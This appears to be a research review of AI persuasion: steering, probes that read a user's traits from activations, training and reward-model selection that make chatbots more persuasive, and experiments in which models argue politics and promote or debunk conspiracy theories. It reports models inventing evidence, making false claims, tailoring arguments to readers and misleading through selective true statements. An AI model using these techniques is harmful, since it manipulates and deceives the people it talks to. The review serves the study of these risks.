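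Sofroniew and colleagues then added emotion vectors to the model's activations, a technique called steering. Adding "blissful" while the model processed a description of an activity made it more likely to prefer that activity, and adding "hostile" made it less likely. They report that emotion vectors also affect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which is closer to persuasion than a preference between activities is. They did not measure whether the steered model's text changed anyone's mind.

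A later paper, *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), used the same approach to score the emotional content of messages between AI agents. It derived new vectors for twelve emotions in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, because vectors found in one model do not carry over directly to another.

### Reading a user's traits from activations

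Researchers usually use a linear probe to find out what information a model's activations contain. A probe is a small classifier, often the same logistic regression that Kosinski and colleagues used on Facebook Likes, but applied to activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probes with brain-imaging studies that decode what a person's brain is representing. A brain scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time, whereas researchers can record every artificial neuron in a model exactly.

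Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to look for a "user model" in Meta's chatbot Llama-2-Chat. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which an imaginary user had a given age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They then ended each conversation with the words "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on) and trained probes on the activations at the last word. The probes were right 94–98% of the time on conversations held back from training.

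Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a classifier that only counted words and short phrases in the same conversations scored 92–98%, because the language models had written the conversations to reveal the trait. Garg concludes that the probe scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users.

Chen and colleagues also tried the system on 19 real people. After six turns, it was right about their age group, gender and education 78% of the time, but guessing that everyone was an adult woman with a degree would have been right about 86% of the time. All 19 had degrees, 11 were women, and nearly all were aged between 18 and 34.

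Natural conversation is a harder test for probes. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes on short introductions containing stereotyped cues, such as a liking for beer to suggest a man. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained similar probes on Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.99 on new examples with planted cues but 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on new ones.

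For the natural conversations, Holmov and colleagues tried to recover what the model would answer if asked about the user, whether or not the answer was true. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes, including the user's income, emotional state and preferred kind of evidence, all of which would help a persuader. They then compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and gave these to a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy gave much the same answers as the first.

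### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can show that a model's activations contain certain information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a shop's security footage may record the colour of every customer's shoes even if the shop doesn't use shoe colour to set prices. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change it in the activations and see whether the output changes.

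Chen and colleagues asked a chatbot about transport to Hawaii, and it suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they shifted its activations towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. A participant who made the same change while planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day itinerary. The activation directions that were best for reading a trait were not the best ones for changing the answers, which is a further reason not to assume that a good probe shows how the model works.

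Holmov and colleagues edited their 128 numbers to change the model's answers about the user, for example from male to female. In Llama, this flipped 78% of the targeted answers, but it also flipped 37% of the answers about the other attributes. Editing the full activations directly flipped 21% of the targeted answers, and a random change of the same size flipped 13%. In two other models, editing the 128 numbers beat editing the full activations by a smaller margin, 13 and 23 percentage points. These results show that a model's internal representation of its user can affect what it writes. Neither team tested whether it makes the model more persuasive.

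### Following persuasion through a dialogue

Probes can also track how a persuasion attempt is going. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on the activations of a small Llama model as it processed dialogues written by GPT-4o. They needed only about 100 examples per category. Separate probes estimated whether the target had been persuaded, what the target's personality was, and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility.

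They then applied the probes to real conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. The probe for success was most accurate around turns 8 to 12 of about 20, when people usually said whether they would give. In dialogues between chatbots, it was accurate only in the last turn or two, because the simulated target typically stayed sceptical until the end and then gave in. Training data made of such dialogues may therefore misrepresent how people change their minds.

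Some of the estimates were wrong. In one conversation, the estimated chance of success fell sharply when the target refused to donate, then rose when the two exchanged friendly goodbyes. In another, the target's agreeableness score dropped when she merely asked for clarification. No method was consistently best at predicting personality. GPT-4 and a human annotator often labelled the persuasion strategy in a message differently, so there were no reliable labels to check the probe's strategy predictions against.

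The small Llama model only processed finished dialogues and did no persuading itself. The study therefore shows that activations contain signs of how a persuasion attempt is going, which may help with detection, but it does not show how a chatbot decides what to say next.

### Persuading without planning around the other person's mind

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines, through models' behaviour, whether a model can plan using theory of mind, the ability to understand people's actions in terms of what they believe and want. To do this, the model would have to find out what someone knows and values, then choose what to tell them.

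In one experimental game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. The target will choose the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular facts, but a different proposal if it learns everything. A persuader that reveals facts at random wins at most 7.5% of games.

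In half the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other half the persuader had to ask. The targets in the first experiment were bots that answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information and changed their choice only when the facts made another proposal better by their assigned values. Later experiments used human targets, who either played a role with assigned values or followed their own. The model was OpenAI's o3, from 2025.

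| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 succeeded | Human persuaders succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |

When o3 could see what the bot knew and valued, it was much better than people at working out which facts to reveal. When these were hidden and it had to ask, it did no better than chance. It asked an average of 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts per game, while human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. When the targets were people with assigned values, and their knowledge and values were hidden, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game but still won half the time. Its lead over human persuaders in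 the two hidden conditions with human targets could be due to chance.

People with assigned values almost never chose worse than the bot would have on the same facts, which is evidence against the explanation that o3 talked people into bad choices. They made the same choice as the bot in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20% and a better one in 19%. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its original choice, while people may have been happy to go along with the persuader. People also volunteered what they wanted to know, so o3 didn't need to ask. Those with their own values could also change their minds about what mattered, and o3 sometimes tried to change them, for instance by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. Mostly, though, o3 supplied a large amount of information.

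The experiments with people are less solid than the one with the bot. Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of 413 games with assigned values and 224 of 422 with people's own values because the target's first choice did not fit those values. The 94% figure comes from 18 games. The researchers also acknowledge that o3's failure with the bot might reflect a general weakness in planning several steps ahead, or trouble with such an uncooperative partner. Newer models may do better. The results do show that a model can persuade people without first finding out much about what they know or want.

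### How training stages change persuasiveness

Post-training changes the numbers a language model uses to compute next-word probabilities from a conversation. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested three stages of post-training on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that others had altered to refuse fewer requests. The model still refused to write more persuasively, so the researchers first trained it on conspiracy websites, which overcame the refusals.

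They then fine-tuned it on arguments from an Anthropic persuasion dataset, adjusting the model to give each next word of those arguments a higher probability. Finally, they used preference optimisation on pairs of arguments for the same claim, where one had changed people's ratings much more than the other. This raised the probability of the more persuasive argument relative to the less persuasive one.

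The experiment randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico. Each text was either neutral or written by GPT-4 or by the model after one of its three training stages. All the models tailored their texts to the reader's profile. Average agreement rose by 0.06 scale points after the neutral texts, 0.10 after those from the conspiracy-trained model, 0.18 after those from the model with persuasive fine-tuning and 0.19 after those from the model with preference optimisation.

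Persuasive fine-tuning produced a gain of 0.30 standard deviations over conspiracy training alone, with a larger gain among readers who had agreed less at the start. Preference optimisation added no detectable gain, perhaps because it reused the same dataset. GPT-4, now an old model, did no better than the neutral texts even though it was given the readers' profiles and instructed to persuade.

The researchers did not preregister the study. No group read texts from a model with persuasive fine-tuning but no conspiracy training, so the fine-tuning might work differently on an ordinary model. The experiment also cannot show whether the fine-tuning makes a model better at answering objections, because participants read fixed texts and could not reply. Testing that would require a study of models trained specifically to persuade in live conversation.

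## Survey experiments with persuasive chatbots

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, studied which "levers" make a chatbot more persuasive. Levers are things a political operator can change, such as the model's size or instructions. They trained models specifically to persuade and tested them, alongside many models without such training, in live conversations with British adults.

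In three preregistered experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 19 models argued about 707 political issues. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but this total counts some of the 42,357 individuals more than once. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and explained their first rating in their own words. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants had to stay for two turns to be paid and could continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns, or nine minutes.

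The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points, and a good part of this effect came from the back-and-forth. A fixed 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 3.6 points more.

### Model size

The researchers measured a model's size by the amount of computation that went into its initial training. For the commercial models they had to use outside estimates. They compared 17 models with no special training in persuasion, from one small enough to run on a phone to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and fitted a straight line:

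effect = constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(computation)

The logarithm means that each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount, 1.59 pp, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13.

The line fits some models much better than others. Hackenburg and colleagues trained all the open models for conversation in the same way, and among these the gain was 1.83 percentage points per tenfold increase. Among models that companies post-trained with their own methods, the gain was 0.32 points, and the data were compatible with no gain. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), though both are probably much larger.

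It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is thought to be the same size, by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation, a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to gain that much from size alone. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training. Because OpenAI's methods are not public, they could not tell which change was responsible or whether anyone at the company had intended the gain.

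### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training of their own. In the first, they fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment.

For the second, they built a separate reward model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. They trained it on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved. Suppose a participant objects that a sugar tax would hurt poor families. The chatbot drafts 12 replies, and the reward model predicts the participant's final rating for each one, based on the conversation so far. The system sends the draft with the highest predicted rating. If the model predicts 48 for a draft about tooth decay and 53 for one about spending the revenue on school meals, the school meals draft ranks higher. The system repeats this at every turn, and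 the participant never sees the rejected drafts.

On two open models, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), selecting replies added 2.3 percentage points to a baseline effect of 7.3. Imitation added 0.3 points, which could be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues report in the preprint that selection raised the smaller model's effect from roughly 6 points to 9. This increase is probably the source of the paper's headline figure, that post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Selection made the smaller model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

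Dalmiere and colleagues found the reverse with fixed texts, where imitating persuasive arguments helped and learning from pairs of better and worse arguments added nothing. The two studies used different models, data and formats, and neither explains the other's result.

Selection by the reward model had a smaller effect on commercial models, adding an average of 0.6 pp to a baseline of 9.8 pp. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. The reward model also chose only among drafts written under the same prompt, so a system that could switch strategies mid-conversation might gain more.

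Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use this method to make a small open model highly persuasive, and so avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That is plausible, but in the experiment the small model's replies were chosen by a reward model, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone without access to either that model or the data would need a substitute, and the study did not test how well a small reward model would do.

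### Prompts, facts and personal data

The researchers also randomly gave the chatbot one of eight system prompts. The basic one instructed it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others instructed it to tell stories, to stress what similar people believe, to argue as in a parliamentary debate, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views at length before arguing (deep canvassing). One described all the strategies and let the chatbot choose.

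The most successful prompt instructed the model to present many facts and plenty of evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, a difference the paper's abstract reports as a 27% gain. The second-best prompt beat the basic prompt by 1.4 points. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, though both have a record of success with human persuaders. They may suit humans better, for example if people doubt that a chatbot's sympathy is real.

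To examine why the information prompt worked, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, with each additional claim corresponding to about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions and 75% among the commercial models.

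These results are good evidence that fact-heavy conversations persuade, but weaker evidence that the number of facts is the cause. The experimenters randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a chatbot sound more expert or write longer replies. The correlation between claim density and persuasion across the prompts was 0.77, but the estimate was imprecise, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

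Personal data helped least, adding an average of 0.4 pp on top of 8.5 pp, and no version added more than 1 pp. In one version, the prompt included the participant's first rating and their reasons for it. In others, the training data or the reward model's inputs also included nine further items, such as age, education and party. However, the comparison group also talked to the chatbot and could tell it their reasons during the conversation, so the experiment measured the value of knowing these things in advance, which is smaller than the value of responding to the person at all.

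### The cost in accuracy

The roughly 91,000 persuasive conversations contained 466,769 checkable claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims. The claims averaged 77, and 81% scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for calling a claim accurate.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

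| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |
| Reward model selects replies (Llama models) | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 pp (could be chance) | +4.9 pp |
| Telling the large Llama model to invent information | −0.7 pp (could be chance) | −2.5 pp |

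The information prompt similarly reduced accuracy in the most persuasive models. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% in the newer GPT-4o, and from 82% to 72% in GPT-4.5 in the third experiment. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under this prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Taking 25 and 10 as round figures, a participant would receive about 16 accurate claims instead of 8, but also 9 or 10 inaccurate ones instead of 2.

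Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for the explanation that the models' errors are a by-product of making so many claims than for the explanation that the models persuaded people by deceiving them. Telling the large Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others. So participants did not seem to find false claims more persuasive than true ones, or to discount them.

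Larger models were more accurate when the researchers had trained all the models in the same way, but size did not guarantee accuracy. More than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in the second experiment were inaccurate, and the much older GPT-3.5 was about 13 percentage points more accurate.

Finally, the researchers estimated what an operator could achieve by combining every method of increasing persuasion. They used a statistical model to predict the effect of each combination from other parts of the data, then examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. They contained 22.5 claims each, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

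### Voters and candidates

People are often unfamiliar with policy questions like those in that study, and may not hold firm opinions on them. Hause Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) tried to change opinions of politicians instead. They recruited thousands of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland around national elections. In the American experiment, before the 2024 election, participants discussed Donald Trump and Kamala Harris with a chatbot. About six minutes of conversation moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

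That is less than half the average effect in the British experiments. The scales and samples differ, but one would expect a smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about, and nearly all Americans had an opinion of Trump in 2024.

Lin and colleagues also concluded that facts help chatbots persuade. In one test, they forbade the chatbot from using facts and evidence. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general. If so, a weaker effect under the ban would not show that facts make chatbots persuasive.

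### Chatbots compared with campaign advertisements

PsyPost describes the four-point shift as considerably larger than the usual effect of political advertising. But Chen, Kalla and Le point out that Lin's team took its figures for advertisements from earlier studies, which had different participants and settings. A proper comparison has to randomly assign people to either a chatbot or an advertisement.

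Older studies comparing AI with human persuaders or human-written messages gave little reason to think that AI had an advantage. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven such studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This figure compares AI with humans, so a value near zero does not mean that AI had almost no effect on people.

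The estimates behind the average also vary considerably, and about three quarters of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues found that a statistical model that included the type of AI, the subject and the format explained most of the variation, and in that model conversations did better than single messages. But the model fitted five such factors to only 12 estimates and ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, so it may have been fitting noise. Their search ended in May 2025, and most of the estimates came from single messages, many written by AI models from 2023 or earlier.

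Chen, Kalla and Le tested more recent models on 19,145 people in two preregistered experiments. In August 2025, they randomly assigned some participants to watch a 30–60 second video advertisement arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower university fees that state residents pay. Others discussed the question with one of four chatbots, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The advertisement increased the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots increased it by an average of 20.3. These figures include support of any strength, so they are not comparable with shifts on a 0–100 scale.

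The experiment was also supposed to compare chatbots with an advertisement against a $15 minimum wage, but a technical fault left the screen blank. The researchers instead used a result from one of their earlier studies and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. This gave an estimated 5.9 pp for the advertisement and 13.6 pp for the chatbots. The researchers criticise this kind of indirect comparison in other studies, although the settings were much more alike here.

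The comparison on immigration is the right one for deciding how to spend a campaign's money, since campaigns now use advertisements. It is less informative about whether AI argues better than people do, because the advertisement lasted a minute at most, while the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words in response to what the participant said. A human volunteer with as much time as the chatbot might also have persuaded people more than the advertisement did.

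A second experiment, in November 2025, used newer models and had them argue against whatever the participant already believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error were too wide to establish the exact order, though Claude had also ranked first and Grok last on average in August. Developers have since replaced all these models.

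### Does the information prompt still work?

In both experiments, Chen, Kalla and Le gave half the chatbots a basic prompt and the other half the information prompt that had done best in the British study. Overall, the information prompt did no better than the basic one.

| Model | Basic prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 pp | 12.7 pp |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
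| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 pp | 18.2 pp |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 pp | 19.2 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 pp | 15.6 pp |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok and harms GPT. The harm to GPT is fairly well established, because it was large and appeared in two models. The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with their margins of error, so it is safer to conclude that the prompt made little difference to them.

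To find out what the successful chatbots were doing, the researchers had a language model compare batches of conversations and propose explanations, which they reduced to ten strategies. Another model then rated 4,790 conversations on each strategy from 1 to 5. Citing sources and numbers had no association with attitude change. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the participant sign a petition or ring a state representative, had the strongest positive association, and GPT-5 used them often under the basic prompt. Rebutting the participant was associated with smaller attitude changes.

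Nobody randomised these strategies, so people's reactions could easily have shaped the chatbot's strategy rather than the reverse. A chatbot is likely to suggest a petition to someone who has begun to agree with it, and to keep rebutting someone who has not. The British finding about facts has stronger support because the researchers assigned the prompts at random. But the newer experiments show that it does not hold for every model. A recent model may already offer as many facts as people can use, in which case asking for more would only crowd out other means of persuasion.

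### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

Most political disputes have true facts on both sides, so these experiments can't show whether a chatbot is just as persuasive when it argues for something false, but experiments on conspiracy theories can. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand devised the basic method in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). A participant describes a conspiracy theory in their own words and rates how likely it is to be true, a chatbot argues against it, and the participant rates it again. They found that these conversations reduced belief.

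Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot could both promote and debunk conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories as false. Starting with unsure people let the researchers compare the two directions of argument without mixing in the many other differences between believers and sceptics.

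| Chatbot | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

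GPT-4o was about equally good at promoting the theory and debunking it, and its standard safeguards made almost no difference. It attempted to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. The experiments had no group without a persuasive conversation, so the separate estimates of how much promoting raised belief and debunking lowered it rely on earlier findings that people's beliefs hardly change when they chat about something unrelated. The gap between the promoting and debunking groups, about 25 points for GPT-4o, does not depend on those findings.

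Large shifts in belief were more common towards the truth than away from it, which the average does not show. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The promoting chatbot more often made people think the theory might be partly true, while the debunking chatbot led a smaller number to abandon it.

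Participants in the first two experiments rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking chatbot's. In a combined analysis of all four experiments, the debunking chatbot got the better ratings, so it is unclear which chatbot people prefer. Either way, they were evidently poor at noticing when a chatbot was misleading them.

### What an instruction to be accurate changes

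In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by almost two thirds, while its ability to debunk them stayed about the same.

Some of the reduction came from the chatbot failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations, and the chatbot often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. When the chatbot did promote the theory, the instruction still reduced its effect to 64% of standard GPT-4o's.

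The apparent conflict with the British finding that false claims add nothing to persuasion probably arises because the two studies gave the chatbots different things to argue for. A chatbot can find enough true evidence to defend a tax, but it soon runs out when arguing that the moon landing was faked, so an instruction to be accurate takes away much of its case. A higher share of false claims did not in itself make a chatbot more persuasive. Gemini's share when promoting conspiracy theories was more than twice Claude's, yet Gemini raised belief by less.

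The chatbot could still mislead people by using true statements to create a false impression, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot would be paltering if it told a tired customer that iron had helped the patients in a hospital trial but left out that all of them were anaemic. Promotion worked fairly well even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. A system that checks claims one at a time would pass most of these conversations, which makes paltering particularly hard to detect.

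A model's own training can have the same effect as the instruction. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave the leading models of early 2026 explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly went along with this. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against it, so people assigned to a GPT-5.2 that was meant to promote it ended up believing the theory 14 points less. The researchers therefore consider such a safeguard feasible, but it was not standard.

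They also found that a correction could undo the damage. In the first experiment, people who had talked to a promoting chatbot were told that it had misled them, then had a second conversation that corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to below its level before the first conversation. People misled outside an experiment will rarely get such a good correction, since this one came immediately and from a source that had access to exactly what the first chatbot had said.

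In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised it by about 9 points, which could be due to chance, even though these models raised belief in the theory about as much when promoting it as they lowered belief when debunking it. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect. For ethical reasons, nobody posted anything, so the experiment measured only intentions.

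### Paid attention and a single sitting

These experiments measure how a conversation affects the people who took part, and the effect on other people could be larger or smaller. The British participants were paid volunteers from an online panel and were not representative of the country, although weighting them by age, sex and education hardly changed the results. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that comparisons between the factors that affect persuasion will probably apply to other groups better than the absolute effect sizes will.

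Payment also secured the participants' attention, whereas a campaign has to find people who will discuss housing policy with a chatbot for nine minutes in their own time. If one voter in 100 did so, and each moved by the British average of 9.4 points, the electorate's average opinion would move by less than 0.1 points.

The experiments also mostly measure opinion within minutes of a single conversation, before participants could hear the other side. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, the British researchers followed up with them and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) argue in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

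## Experiments against human persuaders and on real actions

A chatbot that is more persuasive than a one-minute advertisement could still be less persuasive than a skilled person who has as long to talk. Testing this requires human opponents who are good at persuasion and want to win. A chatbot could also change what people say about a cause without getting them to do anything for it, so experiments also need to measure an action that requires some commitment from the participant, even if only signing a petition.

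### Early contests

The first experiments comparing language models with human persuaders found no consistent advantage for either, and the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found an average difference in persuasiveness close to zero. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that a language model was more likely than a human to increase an opponent's agreement with its side in a live debate, but the human debaters had no financial incentive to win.

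Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online for *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. (Other papers cite an earlier version under Philipp Schoenegger's name.) Some participants took a ten-question quiz, with two possible answers to each question, and earned money for correct answers. Others tried to persuade a quiz taker by chat to choose a particular answer, and earned money when they succeeded. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the persuader's role with a separate group of quiz takers.

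Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was larger for wrong answers. Claude succeeded in persuading quiz takers to give them 46% of the time, compared with 35% for humans. Quiz takers working alone got 70% of the questions right. They got 82% right when Claude argued for the correct answers and 55% when it argued for wrong ones.

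Claude led by about 13 percentage points on the first question, but the lead shrank by about a point with each further question. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did no better than human persuaders overall. It is easy to persuade people in a quiz, since few of them mind much about being wrong on a trivia question.

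### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave the human persuaders far more help. Their four preregistered experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of them dealt with ten British policy issues. Software paired each participant with a human persuader, a language model arguing for the assigned position, or, in the control group, a model that chatted about a non-political topic. Participants rated the position on three 0–100 scales before and after the conversation. Conversations lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes.

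The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. All used the information prompt that had done best in the earlier British survey experiments, which Hackenburg also led. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited from an online panel | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople | Won a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 pp |
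| Elite debaters | Competed at world championships; held about five practice conversations each | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | Had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers; saw the issues a week ahead | 5.9 pp |

These figures pool the policy experiments. The professional canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points relative to the control group, so the AI was nearly twice as effective. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

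An average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average. Their method pulls extreme estimates towards the group's average, which makes exceptional persuaders harder to detect, but without that adjustment, no more people scored above the AI than chance would produce.

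The conditions were not ideal for the human persuaders. Canvassers, who normally work face to face, had to type. The software blocked copying and pasting to keep anyone from pasting in AI-written text, and it stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. The researchers accept that this may have slowed people who would otherwise use prepared answers, and speed turned out to matter a great deal.

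### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead had been 6.0 points in the first experiment, so the coaching may have helped, but this compares separate experiments, and the researchers did not randomly assign debaters to receive coaching.

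The same experiment included a version of the AI held to human speed and length. In the first experiment, debaters had written replies of 54 words on average and taken about 95 seconds over each. The AI wrote 294 words and started almost at once. Delaying the AI's replies was simple, but models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day:

next target = (51 − p × m) ÷ (1 − p)

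Here 51 is the intended average in words, p is the share of planned conversations already collected, and m is the model's average message length so far. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, the next target would be (51 − 24) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words.

The slowed AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds, and it no longer outperformed the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the slowed one by 4.2 points.

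Participants exchanged 6.4 turns with the slowed AI and 4.7 with the debaters, or roughly 350 words compared with 280. The debaters may therefore have been slightly more persuasive per word. That advantage would matter little in practice, because a campaign that uses a chatbot has no reason to slow it down.

### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues believe the extra words persuaded people because they contained more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell only about half as much. If the AI's lead had come from warmth, one would expect those ratings to fall the most.

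Claim density also predicted which groups of persuaders did best. Across 13 conditions, some human and some AI, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the number of claims goes with the same gain. The unrestricted AI gained 4.2 points in going from 12 claims to 37, which is about 1.6 doublings, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was small enough to be due to chance.

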